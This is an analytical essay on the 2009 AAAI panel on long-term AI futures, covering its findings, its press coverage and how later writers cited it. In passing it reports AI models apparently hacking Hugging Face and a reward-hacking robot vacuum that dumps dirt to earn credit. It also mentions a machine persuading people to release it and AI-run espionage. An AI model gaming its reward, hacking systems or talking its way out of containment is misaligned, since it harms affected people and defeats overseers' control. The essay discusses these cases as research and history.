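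Nobody knows how common all this is. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of the data, reports that 67.3 percent of them, or about 560 accounts, used AI for offensive tools such as malware. These figures cover only the people Anthropic caught on its own products. The company also argues that Claude is crucial for defending against such attacks, so it has some commercial interest in how serious they look. There is also evidence from outside the company. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the work of Bengio and colleagues, mentions underground markets that sell ready-made AI tools to people with too little skill to attack on their own.

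The panel's members correctly predicted that both criminals and governments would misuse AI, but they were less accurate in imagining the AI inside the malware. The operators in these cases mostly used a commercial AI system to build and run fairly ordinary malware. This gives the company that owns the system a chance to notice and ban them, which nobody would have had with a self-contained virus.

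### Who pays for an unforeseen accident?

Waltz's group considered liability for "costly, unforeseen behaviors" of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Liability for unforeseen behavior is hard to establish because a victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that somebody was careless about a harm they could have foreseen. Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but the victim must still show that the product was defective.

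In *Scientists, lawyers mull effects of home robots*, an Associated Press article from later that year, Donald (2009) recounted Horvitz's story of getting stuck in a hospital elevator with a washing-machine-sized robot that whirled around and almost knocked him down. If such a robot learned a faster route through a ward and injured a patient on the way, the manufacturer and the hospital could each plausibly blame the other, since the manufacturer did not program the route, the hospital did not choose it, and no part of the robot broke. If a nurse was supposed to be watching the robot, both could blame the nurse.

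The European Union has since made it easier to hold AI makers liable for defective products. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A court can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology is so complex that the victim would have excessive difficulty proving it. This helps with opaque systems, but judges will still have to decide whether unexpected behavior that a machine has learned counts as a defect.

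The directive does not deal with crimes. Grosz and Stone highlighted a warning in AI100's 2016 report that courts would have to "puzzle through" whom to hold accountable when AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models is such a case because many crimes require intent, and it is unclear whether any person intended the hack.

### Advice on treatment and targets

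The same group considered systems that would make high-stakes decisions, or advise people on them, in areas such as medical therapy and targeting weapons. The distinction between deciding and advising matters in law and ethics because it determines whether a person is responsible. It matters less in practice if the person nearly always follows the advice.

Suppose a diagnostic program is wrong in 5 of every 100 cases, and the doctor who reviews its advice catches one of the five mistakes. Patients still get the wrong diagnosis in 4 of every 100 cases, even though a doctor made every decision. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of the work of Bengio and colleagues by the German news site heise online, describes early evidence that dependence on AI promotes this "automation bias", a tendency to trust a system's results without enough scrutiny.

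Delaying the use of AI can also harm patients. Horvitz argued in 2014 that machine learning could already improve healthcare and that its slow adoption meant "unnecessary deaths". If doctors working without the program would be wrong in 8 cases out of 100, patients are better off with the program, even with an inattentive doctor, than without it. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that people were usefully applying general-purpose AI in healthcare, though rates of use varied widely around the world.

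The 2009 accounts differ slightly on weapons. Horvitz and Selman wrote of systems that "might one-day" have a role in targeting, while The New York Times reported that the scientists agreed that robots able to kill autonomously were already here or soon would be. Horvitz's memo supports the newspaper's version. He wrote that militaries had used AI for decades in weapons that advise people, navigate and target with varying degrees of autonomy.

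Later assessments often left out machines that choose targets. AI100's first study panel limited itself to life in cities, which excluded military uses, as Grosz and Stone acknowledged. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a chapter on biological and chemical risks but none on such machines. Governments seem to care a great deal about them. The Russian-linked group in Anthropic's 2026 report spent several days taking apart the stolen software of a drone's vision system, and seemed particularly interested in AI for military drones.

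### Machines that appear to care

Waltz's group also asked about the implications of systems that seem "to care and nurture" when "such feelings do not exist in reality". Horvitz had built such a system, the program that told a mother it was sorry to hear about her sick child. He told The New York Times that a physician had praised the idea of responding to a patient's emotions but said, "I have no time for that."

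The physician's remark is a good argument for such systems but also a reason to worry about them. A patient may well prefer simulated sympathy to none. But people normally take sympathy as a sign that someone cares what happens to them, so they trust that person with secrets and follow their advice. A program can express sympathy without caring, and a company can adjust the program to keep people talking.

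Some of the harm comes from deception, and honesty would remove it. In 2014 Horvitz asked whether systems that sound like people on the telephone should have to disclose that they are automated. Dependence is harder to address, because people can become attached to something that they know is a machine. (Horvitz and Selman took it for granted that the machines would have no feelings. Horvitz's memo treated machine consciousness as an open question for philosophers.)

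This concern has come true, at least for a minority of users. The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026) cites Bengio and colleagues' finding that some people are developing "pathological" emotional dependence on chatbots. It also reports OpenAI's figure that about 0.15 percent of its users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading AI systems have 700 million or more weekly users, and the same share of that total would be over a million people. The figure does not show that the chatbots made the attachment a problem, since lonely people may be more likely to seek them out.

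Lawmakers have started with disclosure. A 2025 California law requires companies that run companion chatbots to tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. China has also drawn up rules for humanlike systems. The interim report was right to recommend bringing in psychologists as well as lawyers on this topic, because a disclosure rule does little for someone who already knows the chatbot is AI and still depends on it.

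### What the list left out

The interim report does not mention jobs, which is surprising because AAAI had asked the panel to reflect on socioeconomic issues and the members evidently did. According to The New York Times, they saw a legitimate concern that technology would destroy "a widening range of jobs", and they discussed self-driving cars, software assistants and household robots as threats to employment. Horvitz told the newspaper that the panel's report would deal with socioeconomic issues. The chairs may have been saving the subject for the final report.

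The effects on employment were still uncertain in early 2026. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* says Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI agents, for now, complement workers rather than replace them. heise online adds that overall employment may not fall, but that demand for entry-level positions in creative professions is declining. The panel's members were right to worry about jobs, but in 2009 they had mostly discussed driving and housework, and they probably would not have guessed that AI might affect illustrators' jobs before taxi drivers' jobs.

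Bias is a more serious omission, because it does not appear in the press accounts either. A program that learns from old decisions can repeat whatever was unfair about them. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but police patrol the first twice as heavily and so record 200 offenses there and 100 in the second. A program that learns from these records will recommend sending two-thirds of the patrols to the first district. The police will again record twice as many offenses there, and the new data will seem to confirm the recommendation.

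This problem could arise with the AI that existed in 2009, and several members of the AAAI panel were experts in machine learning. Horvitz's memo covers many other subjects but does not discuss it either. AI100's study panel included it in 2016. Grosz and Stone quoted that panel's warning that predictive policing might unjustifiably target innocent people, and its hope that well-designed tools could reduce human bias.

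The members also seem to have given little thought to concentration of power. Horvitz and Selman expected toolkits to spread AI methods to many developers outside research. This happened, but the most capable systems came from a small number of companies, partly because training them is so expensive. Bengio and colleagues cite hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data center investments. As a result, Anthropic could decide on its own to shut down the accounts of a state's spies. Most people will approve of that decision, but the interim report did not consider this kind of power. The subject's place was still uncertain in 2026. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw named it in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the report has no separate chapter on it.

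In 2014, Horvitz filled another gap by asking what would happen to democracy if people could train systems to change how others vote, perhaps without those voters noticing. The panel had considered software that studies people in order to rob them. Such software needs much the same information to persuade people, but the interim report mentions only the "costly actions" of malware.

### Near term and long term

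The panel's division of its work made sense for the AI of 2009. Dietterich pointed out at the July briefing that much AI research aimed at "idiot-savants", systems that were good at one narrow task. If every system does only one thing, medical mistakes by a diagnostic program and theft by a virus have little to do with a machine that improves itself, so researchers can study those harms first and leave self-improvement for later.

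Dietterich also said that the singularity was perhaps "not the biggest of our worries". He was right for at least the next 15 years. People used AI to deceive, spy and steal well before anyone could point to an intelligence explosion, and anyone who followed the panel's advice in 2009 would have worked on problems that turned out to be real.

But the shorter-term problems could take many years to arrive. The first large espionage campaign that Anthropic said was carried out mainly by AI came 16 years after the interim report. The members' most optimistic estimate for human-level AI was 20 years, or 2029. Under that estimate, researchers who waited for the shorter-term problems to arrive before starting on the longer-term ones would have had about four years left.

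The division also depended on AI systems staying narrow. In 2018, Grosz and Stone still called a general-purpose capability "science fiction", but Bengio and colleagues use "general-purpose AI" for existing systems that can do many kinds of tasks. People have used Claude both for research on improving AI and for espionage, and a weakness in its training to refuse dangerous requests affects both uses. Researchers therefore cannot assign the near-term and long-term risks to different systems.

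Much of the research that the two groups requested also overlaps. Fluid transitions to human control and machines that accurately report their own goals and uncertainties are small-scale versions of what people would need to keep control of a very capable system. In 2016 Horvitz listed "Learn & represent human values" among the panel's legal and ethical findings, though those words are not in the interim report. A machine would need that ability to care for a patient, and would need it even more if it were designing its own successor. The phone virus also belongs on both lists. The members who discussed it imagined software that studies people, hides what it is doing and acts without guidance. An AI system with those abilities would be hard to control even if no thief had sent it.

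## How the press reported it

Few people outside AI could have known most of these findings when they first heard of the panel. The New York Times published John Markoff's article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* on 25 July 2009, ten days after the briefing in Pasadena, and ran it on the front page that Sunday. New Scientist published its own article on Monday. The interim report is dated only August 2009, so these two articles were the main public account of the panel's views for one to five weeks.

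These two articles made up most of the original reporting. AAAI's page on the Asilomar meeting, hosted on Horvitz's website, lists only these two under "some media coverage". Much of what other outlets published that summer reprinted Markoff's article or commented on it.

### "Impressed and alarmed"

Markoff opened with a robot that recharges itself, computer viruses that no one can stop, and Predator drones that come close to killing autonomously. The caption under a photograph of the robot was "Servant now, master later?" He then wrote that the scientists were "impressed and alarmed by advances in artificial intelligence" and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of control.

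The reassurance comes later, in the fifth paragraph, where the scientists agree that they are a long way from Hal, and in the sixth, where they discount highly centralized superintelligence. The next sentence begins with "But" and is about robots that can kill.

Most of the worries that Markoff attributed to the scientists were about criminals, lost jobs, computer worms and autonomous weapons, and had little to do with machines outsmarting people. A computer worm, or a synthetic voice used by a thief, can do harm without being smarter than a person. The headline therefore tied the scientists' worry to a prospect that most of them doubted. Editors usually write newspaper headlines, so Markoff may not be responsible for this one.

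More importantly, Markoff did not report what the panel thought of the singularity. He explained Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's Singularity, and said that Joy found the idea unnerving and Kurzweil welcomed it. A panelist could doubt a "highly centralized" superintelligence and still expect an explosion, since thousands of separate machines could in principle improve themselves. A reader could easily have finished the article believing that the panel considered the singularity a serious danger.

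The table compares the article's main claims with those that Horvitz and Selman published a few weeks later.

| Subject | The New York Times, July | Horvitz and Selman, August |
|---|---|---|
| The scientists' mood | "Impressed and alarmed" by advances | "Deep enthusiasm and optimism"; progress "somewhat disappointing" |
| Limits on research | Scientists are debating them | No limits proposed; more research on several subjects |
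| Intelligence explosion | Explained, without the panel's opinion | "Overall skepticism" |
| Loss of control | The panel's report will try to assess it | Large-scale loss is doubtful |
| Weapons | Robots that kill autonomously are here or coming soon | AI might one day make or advise on targeting decisions |
| Jobs | A legitimate concern | Not mentioned |

Some of these differences are matters of emphasis, since a researcher can be both enthusiastic about AI and alarmed about what criminals will do with it. The claim about limits on research also had some basis, because AAAI had asked the panel whether research guidelines would be worthwhile.

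The article's only example of a limit is that scientists might do some research in a high-security laboratory. Markoff did not make clear who suggested this. It would allow the research but restrict where people do it. It sounds like an idea from biology, where sealed rooms contain dangerous microbes. It is less obviously suited to software, particularly if Vinge was right that a clever enough machine could persuade people to let it out.

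### What the participants told reporters

Horvitz told Markoff that computer scientists had to respond to the idea of superintelligent machines and of AI systems running amok. His remark that technologists were "replacing religion" was about why such ideas appeal to people, not whether they are true, since people can like a sound argument for religious reasons. The remark helps to explain why he wanted a statement from the field. If influential people expected something like the Rapture from AI, a society of AI researchers needed to address it. Singularity University, a new organization in Silicon Valley, had begun teaching courses that summer to prepare a "cadre" who would shape the coming advances.

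But Horvitz told the newspaper he was hopeful that AI would benefit people and perhaps even make up for some human failings.

Neither Markoff's article nor the one in New Scientist shows that Mitchell had come to expect a singularity soon. Markoff introduced Mitchell's remarks by writing that the meeting had changed his thinking, which makes it sound as though Mitchell no longer doubted Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions. But the concern Mitchell named there was personal data, and in New Scientist he talked about organized crime.

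Berg's advice to talk to the public before people take sides supports the panel's decision to speak up while there was no emergency. It gives less support to the panel's methods, since the members met in private and gave interviews before publishing anything that readers could compare with the newspaper's account. An alarming front-page headline could itself help harden opinion in the way Berg feared.

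### New Scientist's version

Campbell began his New Scientist article almost as dramatically, with an invasion of intelligent machines, conscious computers and a virus that can mimic a phone's owner. He wrote that leading researchers were worried enough to spend a year discussing the risks. The rest of the article is closer to the interim report than Markoff's is. Campbell reported directly that most members doubted an intelligence explosion in the foreseeable future, and he called the phone virus a more realistic concern.

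He had the advantage of reporting on a public event, the July briefing, and much of his article covers what the members said there. Markoff relied on interviews and wrote mainly about the private meeting in February, though he could probably have learned of the same doubts, since the briefing took place ten days before his article appeared.

Campbell also sought an outside opinion from Peter Szolovits, who did AI research at MIT and had taken no part in the study. Szolovits agreed that ordinary devices had become complicated enough to have unintended consequences or to let criminals in. He said there were a few thousand lines of code on his phone and "I sure as hell haven't verified all of them." The true number was probably in the millions, which strengthens his point. The problem he described does not require intelligent machines, and it illustrates why the panel wanted research on verifying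 complex systems.

Selman, the study's co-chair, asked in the same article what the responsibility of an AI researcher was, and answered, "We're starting to think about it." That was a modest answer after about a year of study, and he sounds neither alarmed nor entirely comfortable.

### How the story changed in retelling

Deccan Herald's *Oversmart robots have scientists worried* reprints Markoff's article under a new headline. Here's the News' *Relying on technology may lead to dire results or danger, say scientists* (2009) is a clipping of a shortened version from 27 July. It keeps alarming details such as the unstoppable viruses, the drones and the "impressed and alarmed" scientists, and it still reports that the group discounted centralized superintelligence. But it leaves out Hal, Mitchell, Berg and the high-security laboratory, so its readers learned that scientists were debating limits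 on research but not what any limit might be.

*When robots outsmart us*, a round-up of opinion in The Week, described AAAI as considering "self-imposed limits" on technology that could "run amok", such as killing drones or unstoppable viruses. This went further than Markoff's article, which presented systems running amok as a notion that Horvitz thought scientists should respond to.

By 31 July, Voice of San Diego (2009), a local news site, had asked the AI researcher Jason Fleischer about a concern that "we are in a period of" an intelligence explosion. Nobody on the panel is known to have claimed that one was already happening. The interviewer also described an intelligence explosion as smart machines reproducing themselves, as in the *Terminator* films, which is not what Good meant by the term.

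### Researchers and bloggers respond

The machine ethicists Wallach and Allen were puzzled that the story had made the front page. On their blog, Moral Machines (2009), they wrote that there was "no immediate news here", since the meeting was five months old and the report had no release date. They also complained that Markoff had named only two of the attendees. The criticism was fair, because readers could not judge how much weight to give the group's views without knowing who was in it.

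Fortnow wrote that the article "read a bit like a bad science fiction story", but he did not dismiss the panel, because he knew several of the members and considered many of them reasonable people. He could also ask McAllester what he thought. Someone who had read only Markoff's article would not have known that McAllester was a member.

Fleischer gave the most careful response. He worked at the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego, where he ran robots through mazes to study memory, and he had not been at Asilomar. His reasoning went roughly like this:

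1. Engineers can fairly easily build a machine that learns a limited, well-defined task.
2. Nobody had built one with flexible general intelligence, which can apply what it has learned to new situations.
3. The problem was therefore not imminent.
4. If Kurzweil was right, however, progress would be slow for a long time and then suddenly very fast, and by then it would be too late to start thinking.

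Conclusion: people should discuss the problem now, even though it is probably far away.

Fleischer doubted that the fast transition would come soon, but he saw that his doubt was not a reason to wait. This is better reasoning than going straight from "not soon" to "not worth worrying about". He also made much the same point as Berg, that public fear can "totally disable an entire research field" even if its researchers behave ethically.

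His forecast was weaker. He expected little progress on flexible intelligence until scientists understood the nervous system better, and admitted that he was "a little prejudiced" because this was his own work. Companies have since built general-purpose systems without that understanding. He also wrongly believed that Kurzweil had helped organize the Asilomar meeting, an understandable mistake because Markoff's article discussed Kurzweil but did not list the panel's members.

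The bloggers quoted in The Week mostly used the story to say what they already thought about technology. Joe Windish considered "fear-filled skepticism" of technology a bigger threat than any robot, and pointed out that people already depended on machines for much of their calculating. Phil Bowermaster thought robot police might be an improvement because nobody could sensibly accuse a robot of racial profiling, though a program that learns from biased police records could do something very similar. Ian Gray thought the panel's supposed alarm was justified, and cited an article by two scientists who argued that a self-aware internet might already exist. The panel had discounted that scenario.

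### Radio, and a calmer story in December

In the summer of 2009, people had to rely mostly on print to learn what the panel thought. There is no clear record of a broadcast interview with Horvitz or Selman about it that year. Horvitz's *Resources for the General Reader* lists a radio discussion of AI's long-term directions on a Los Angeles public station and an undated appearance on Charlie Rose's television show. The radio discussion is probably the program described in LAist's *Artificial Intelligence*, in which Horvitz appeared with the neuroscientist Christof Koch and David Levy, who wrote a book on love and sex with robots. That program aired during AAAI's 2010 conference in Atlanta.

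The next substantial article was Donald's December story for the Associated Press about living with robots at home, which the Bend Bulletin in Oregon ran as *Haywire robots no longer just plot devices* (2009). Despite the headline, it was much closer to the coverage the panel wanted. Donald wrote that experts did not expect anything like *The Terminator*, then turned to practical questions. Ryan Calo of Stanford explained that a manufacturer might not always be liable when a robot went wrong, because owners can give it instructions and other companies can add software. The head of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner described a soldier who carried a damaged robot named Scooby off a battlefield in Iraq to have it repaired.

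Horvitz told Donald that the panel would recommend research into people's psychological reactions to robots and into machines that can explain their reasoning. Both ideas were already in the interim report, which Donald did not mention. She wrote instead that a report was due in 2010, so Horvitz had apparently not yet given up on a final one. She also described the panel as a study of "human-robot interactions", which was only one of its subjects. Her story was calm partly because it left out the intelligence explosion.

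Wallach and Allen's blog, Moral Machines, criticized the story instead for making Asimov's laws seem the right place to start. In July the blog had featured an alternative by the researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards. Another law lets a robot protect itself only if it can still hand over control smoothly. These rules are much more useful to a hospital buying a robot than a command never to cause harm. The rule about handing over control is also close to the "fluid transitions" that the panel recommended.

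### Was the "overall comfort" a reply?

A few weeks after a front-page story about worried scientists, Horvitz and Selman wrote of "the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". No source establishes whether they meant this as a correction.

The chairs may have been responding to the July articles. The timing and their effort to play down the parallel with 1975 fit that explanation, but they never mentioned the articles and attributed the public's fears to novels, films and futurists. Bill Hibbard, in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010), also interpreted their advice on outreach as an attempt to calm fears raised by films. He was an outside critic, so his interpretation doesn't show what the chairs intended.

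The panel aimed to respond to public fears before the press covered it, since the terms of reference on AAAI's page already included that aim. Campbell's account of the July briefing also shows that most members were skeptical before Markoff's article came out, so the article did not cause their skepticism. The chairs may still have chosen the word "comfort" with the article's headline in mind.

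## How both sides cited it

People could cite the interim report either to dismiss radical outcomes or to support a research program, depending on which of two neighboring sentences they quoted. In Horvitz and Selman's text, the first sentence describes "overall skepticism", and the second begins with "Nevertheless" and supports research on verification. The advice to tell people about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" follows a few lines later.

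All the known quotations of it in arguments about AI come from people who were worried, although skeptics might seem the most likely to quote it. Hibbard quoted it in August 2010, three months after a commenter did so on an online forum that Yudkowsky had founded. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) quoted it in support of a research agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which AAAI's own magazine had first printed in 2015. Yampolskiy (2021) quoted it in *AI Risk Skepticism* as an example of the attitude he was criticizing.

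Others referred to the panel without quoting it. McGinnis's 2010 law journal essay, *Accelerating AI*, cited the New York Times article about it. A May 2023 copy of Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* mentions the meeting. The interim report also appeared in the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, whose contents are listed on the web page *The Singularity Hypothesis*.

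| Who | When | What they used | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum commenter | May 2010 | The skepticism, the "low likelihood" and the "overall comfort" | To complain that the panel had published no justification |
| Hibbard | August 2010 | The "low likelihood" | To criticize experts for calming the public |
| McGinnis | 2010 | The New York Times' article | To illustrate fears he thought overblown |
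| Editors of *Singularity Hypotheses* | 2012 | The whole interim report | To open the part of the book on skepticism |
| Arel | 2012 | The whole interim report | To warn against dismissing human-level AI |
| Vinge | 2012 | Two points he agreed with | To recommend better tools for collaboration |
| Russell and colleagues | 2015 | The skepticism about an explosion and the requests for research | To support research on long-term control |
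| Yampolskiy | 2021 | The skepticism and the advice on outreach | To illustrate AI risk skepticism and propose a remedy |
| Wikipedia | 2023 copy | The 2009 meeting | To trace the history of concern about AI |

### The verdict of the field

It is surprisingly hard to find examples of people citing the panel against alarm by arguing that leading AI researchers had looked into an intelligence explosion and doubted it. The nearest is *Singularity Hypotheses*, whose editors put the interim report at the start of "Part 4: Skepticism". That label fits the passage on an intelligence explosion, but not the longer passages on privacy, malware and liability, where the members raised concerns. The placement also doesn't necessarily mean that the editors wanted readers to defer to the panel.

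Policy documents from 2016 appeal to expert opinion, but apparently not to the panel's. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reprinted parts of the public comments on AI that the White House had requested. In its comment, AAAI said that "most AI researchers are skeptical" about superintelligent AI as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AAAI also asked for better communication with the public about AI's benefits, much as McAllester's group had seven years earlier. The passages MIRI reprinted cite neither the panel nor any other evidence of what most researchers thought.

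Despite this skepticism, AAAI called in the same reply for urgent research to make AI methods safer, and it wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The panel had similarly combined doubt with caution.

The White House report cited a "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" that general AI was at least decades away. But it also cited a survey in which half of the researchers gave human-level AI at least a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, then 24 years away. Those researchers could hardly have been confident that it would take more than two decades, so experts probably agreed less than the word "consensus" implies.

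The officials had a better argument, which did not depend on forecasting how likely an intelligence explosion is. They thought the government should do almost the same things whether or not the long-term fears were justified, namely deal with existing risks and fund research on longer-term ones. This argument works well for research on computer security, which is useful either way. It works less well for a rule limiting how much AI research companies may hand over to AI systems, because such a rule might not be worth imposing unless the fears had some basis.

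Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, did treat the panel's skepticism as a verdict, but he did so to attack it. He quoted the panel's doubts about both an intelligence explosion and a loss of control, but left out the next sentence, which began with "Nevertheless" and called for research on the behavior of complex systems.

It is unclear what he was accusing the panel of. He distinguished skeptics, who doubt the AI safety community's consensus about superintelligence, from "AI Risk Deniers", who reject all concern about AI, including concern about systems already in use. The quotation comes directly after his description of the deniers. The members were not deniers in that sense, since they worried about privacy, criminals and unforeseen accidents. "Skeptics" fits much better, although in 2009 there was hardly an AI safety community whose consensus they could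 doubt.

Yampolskiy compared the harm from such denial to the delays that climate-change denial had caused. The comparison is weak for the question the panel considered. Climate scientists can measure warming, but nobody can test superintelligent systems, because they do not exist yet. The evidence of risk from them is therefore weaker, as Yampolskiy acknowledged.

### Complaints of complacency

The forum commenter had only just heard of the interim report in May 2010, nine months after its date, and had found nothing from the panel that justified its position. The complaint was fair. McAllester's group had recommended "sharing the rationale" for why scientists were comfortable, so readers had good reason to expect one. But the commenter's quotation used an ellipsis to skip from the skepticism to the advice on outreach. The omitted text included the panelists' remark that technical work would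 help people understand how likely an intelligence explosion was, which makes the panel sound less certain.

People soon remembered the report in a cruder form. In 2011 another forum user wanted to know what mainstream AI researchers thought about the risk, and could recall only a conference report to the effect that some people think powerful AI might be dangerous, but it isn't. A reader replied with the actual passage and with McAllester's email, in which the group's chair declined to dismiss an AI chain reaction. The exchange shows how influential a few sentences could be when hardly anyone else had spoken for the field.

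Hibbard's *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* uses even less of the text, quoting only the advice to tell people about the low likelihood of radical outcomes. It then groups the panel with Kurzweil and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier as people trying to calm the public. The grouping is odd because Horvitz and Selman had presented Kurzweil as one of the radicals.

He began his case against all three by claiming that machines much more intelligent than people would probably exist within the lifetimes of children already born. He argued that the mind has a physical basis and that technology can eventually do anything physically possible. He also pointed to IBM's Watson, a program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* about as well as human champions and had learned language from statistics on huge amounts of text. He predicted that once machines could connect language with sensory data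 in the same way, anyone who claimed they did not understand language would lose the debate with them.

Knowing that human-level AI is physically possible does not establish when it will arrive, though, and the panel's members already agreed that it was possible in principle. Hibbard's evidence from Watson was more useful because it concerned the pace of progress. He saw promise in learning from large amounts of text when many researchers were disappointed with their field.

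Hibbard granted that the panel might be right to doubt that people would lose control of machines, but he thought the people in control could do great harm. Intelligent machines might put large numbers of people out of work, or give a dictator an army of robots that nobody could defeat. He also expected a new kind of inequality. If people could buy bigger artificial brains, the rich could become more intelligent and then use their intelligence to become richer. The most intelligent might speak languages that ordinary people could not learn, and the law might give ordinary people fewer rights, as it does children and animals.

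This criticism of the interim report was fair, since the report left out such concentrations of power. Hibbard was less fair in suggesting that the experts were assuring people there was nothing to worry about. The members had also discussed jobs, privacy and weapons, though readers could not have known this from the sentence he quoted alone.

### The commentaries by Arel and Vinge

*Singularity Hypotheses* printed two short commentaries after Horvitz and Selman's text. Arel's was the more critical. He warned that dismissing dramatic scenarios might prove a historical mistake, and proposed assuming that human-level AI was plausible and asking what would follow. He asked how long people would have before they lost control of the development of "this new life form", and whether anyone could keep the technology away from adversaries. He also asked how machines with human-level intelligence but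 without humanlike minds would treat people, and whether a conflict of interests with them could end in catastrophe.

Arel admitted that nobody could answer these questions fully yet, and concluded that open-mindedness was "the logical position to take". This is a sensible response to a lack of evidence, but it gives no guidance on how much effort to spend on each scenario. He cautioned against discarding the possibility of human-level AI, but the panel had not discarded it. Tambe's group also shared his concern about malicious use.

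Vinge's commentary was friendlier than his 1993 lecture would suggest. He "especially" agreed with the panel that explicit AI research is only part of a very large human undertaking, since demand for better computing and automation comes from almost everywhere, and that better hardware and software for collaboration matter. He considered these collaboration tools, along with continued discussion, the most important measure for assuring a good outcome.

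He added that the Singularity was very different from climate change, and that talk of it was only partly about avoiding disaster. In his view, nobody needed to "cry in the wilderness" for help, because more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons. He does not explain in the commentary how this optimism fits with the worries in his 1993 lecture.

Vinge did not comment on the panel's doubts about a "coming singularity", though he had popularized the word, so his agreement about collaboration does not show that he had come to share its skepticism. It may even suggest the opposite. The panel wanted people and computers to work together better as a shorter-term goal, but Vinge had long considered close links between them one of the routes to superhuman intelligence, so he could welcome the same research as a step toward the Singularity.

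### The sentence after "Nevertheless"

Russell and colleagues cited the panel three times. In their introduction, they described their agenda as a natural continuation of the panel's work and other efforts. Later they listed the panel among projects on the professional ethics of computer scientists. They quoted it only near the end, in a passage on keeping control of very capable systems.

The quotation keeps the panel's statement that "There was overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion", then skips with an ellipsis to the requests for research on verification and on a better definition of the term. The omitted words include the panel's skepticism about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems", which was the most relevant part of the sentence for a passage about control.

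Their summary also went a little beyond the source. They wrote that past and current projects had highlighted research on superintelligence and intelligence explosions as potentially valuable for "maintaining reliable control in the long term". The panelists who wanted such research hoped it would clarify how likely an explosion was and what risks it carried. The panel did not give control as the purpose, though understanding a risk can help people control a system. Its hope that verification would "minimize unexpected outcomes" was closer to control.

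Even so, this is the fullest of the known quotations, and the only one to include both the doubts and the call for research. Russell and colleagues also thanked Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich and Parkes, among others, for feedback. The panel's chairs therefore had some chance to object if they thought the agenda misused their work, though the acknowledgment does not mean that they approved every word.

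The agenda made the request for verification much more specific. It separated verification, which asks whether engineers built a system right, from validity, which asks whether they built the right system. Its example was a robot vacuum cleaner that gets credit for the dirt it collects, so it can keep dumping out the same dirt and cleaning it up again. An engineer could prove that this robot meets its specification even though it leaves the floor dirty.

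Russell and colleagues also raised a problem that matters only if an intelligence explosion is possible. A machine that redesigns itself would have to verify its successor, but under Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency. A machine therefore cannot straightforwardly prove that a successor using the same kind of reasoning will reason correctly. They said it was unclear whether anyone could get around this. The panelists' request for work on "accelerating intelligences" might have produced this sort of technical question.

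### Attention from serious scientists

Some authors cared mainly that the meeting had happened. The 2023 version of Wikipedia's article *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* lists the meeting after Joy's essay in a history of fears about AI. In such a history, a meeting of experts can count as a sign of concern, whatever they concluded. By October 2026, Wikipedia's editors had removed the meeting from that history, which went directly from Joy to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

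McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, used the press coverage similarly. He cited Markoff's article for the claim that experts had expressed concern about the growing power of computers, particularly as the basis of new weapons such as Predator drones. He then called fears of both uncontrollable machines and robotic warfare overblown.

McGinnis, a skeptic, cited Markoff's article as evidence of alarm, although the panel it covered was mostly skeptical. He would have found support for his view in the interim report, but Markoff's article did not include the panel's view of an intelligence explosion.

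But his skepticism differed from the panel's. He thought machines might well surpass people, and cited estimates that computer hardware would match the brain between 2025 and 2030. He doubted such machines would be malevolent, and thought heavy regulation would only help hostile countries get ahead. He wanted the US government to support research on "friendly AI" instead. That made him an ally of the Singularity Institute on research funding, though he rejected its level of alarm.

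In 2025 and 2026 the panel seems to have mostly disappeared from the debate. In its section on critiques of the intelligence explosion, *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several skeptical analyses, the latest from 2024, but not the panel. It does cite Yampolskiy's survey, which presents the panel as an example of misplaced skepticism.

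### When is a panel's opinion evidence?

Most people cannot evaluate a technical argument about self-improving machines, so it is reasonable for them to ask what AI researchers think. Researchers know which problems have proved hard to solve and which demonstrations are less impressive than they look. If the best-informed people mostly doubt a prediction, others should normally take it less seriously. This argument from expert authority is a good one in many fields, including medicine, where patients rely on it when they take a doctor's advice.

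Yampolskiy objected that AI researchers are the wrong experts. Someone who knows everything about cement, he wrote, does not necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits. The analogy works for questions about what a superintelligent machine would do and whether people could control it, since few AI researchers had studied those questions in 2009. It works less well for whether anybody could build such a machine soon, because the panel's members were among the best people to ask about that.

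He also argued that scientific facts do not depend on a vote. If every mathematician believed that 2 + 2 = 5, they would all be wrong. That is true, but someone who cannot check a difficult theorem has excellent reason to believe it if every mathematician does. Yampolskiy relied on expert agreement too when he cited a "broad consensus" in the AI safety community. That consensus has a weakness, because people who are already worried about AI are more likely to take up AI safety.

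The same goes for his point about conflicts of interest. AI researchers may not want to believe that their work needs restrictions, and he compared them with the tobacco and oil companies that denied their products were harmful. But people who work on AI risk also benefit if others take the risk seriously. These incentives are a reason to ask both groups for their arguments.

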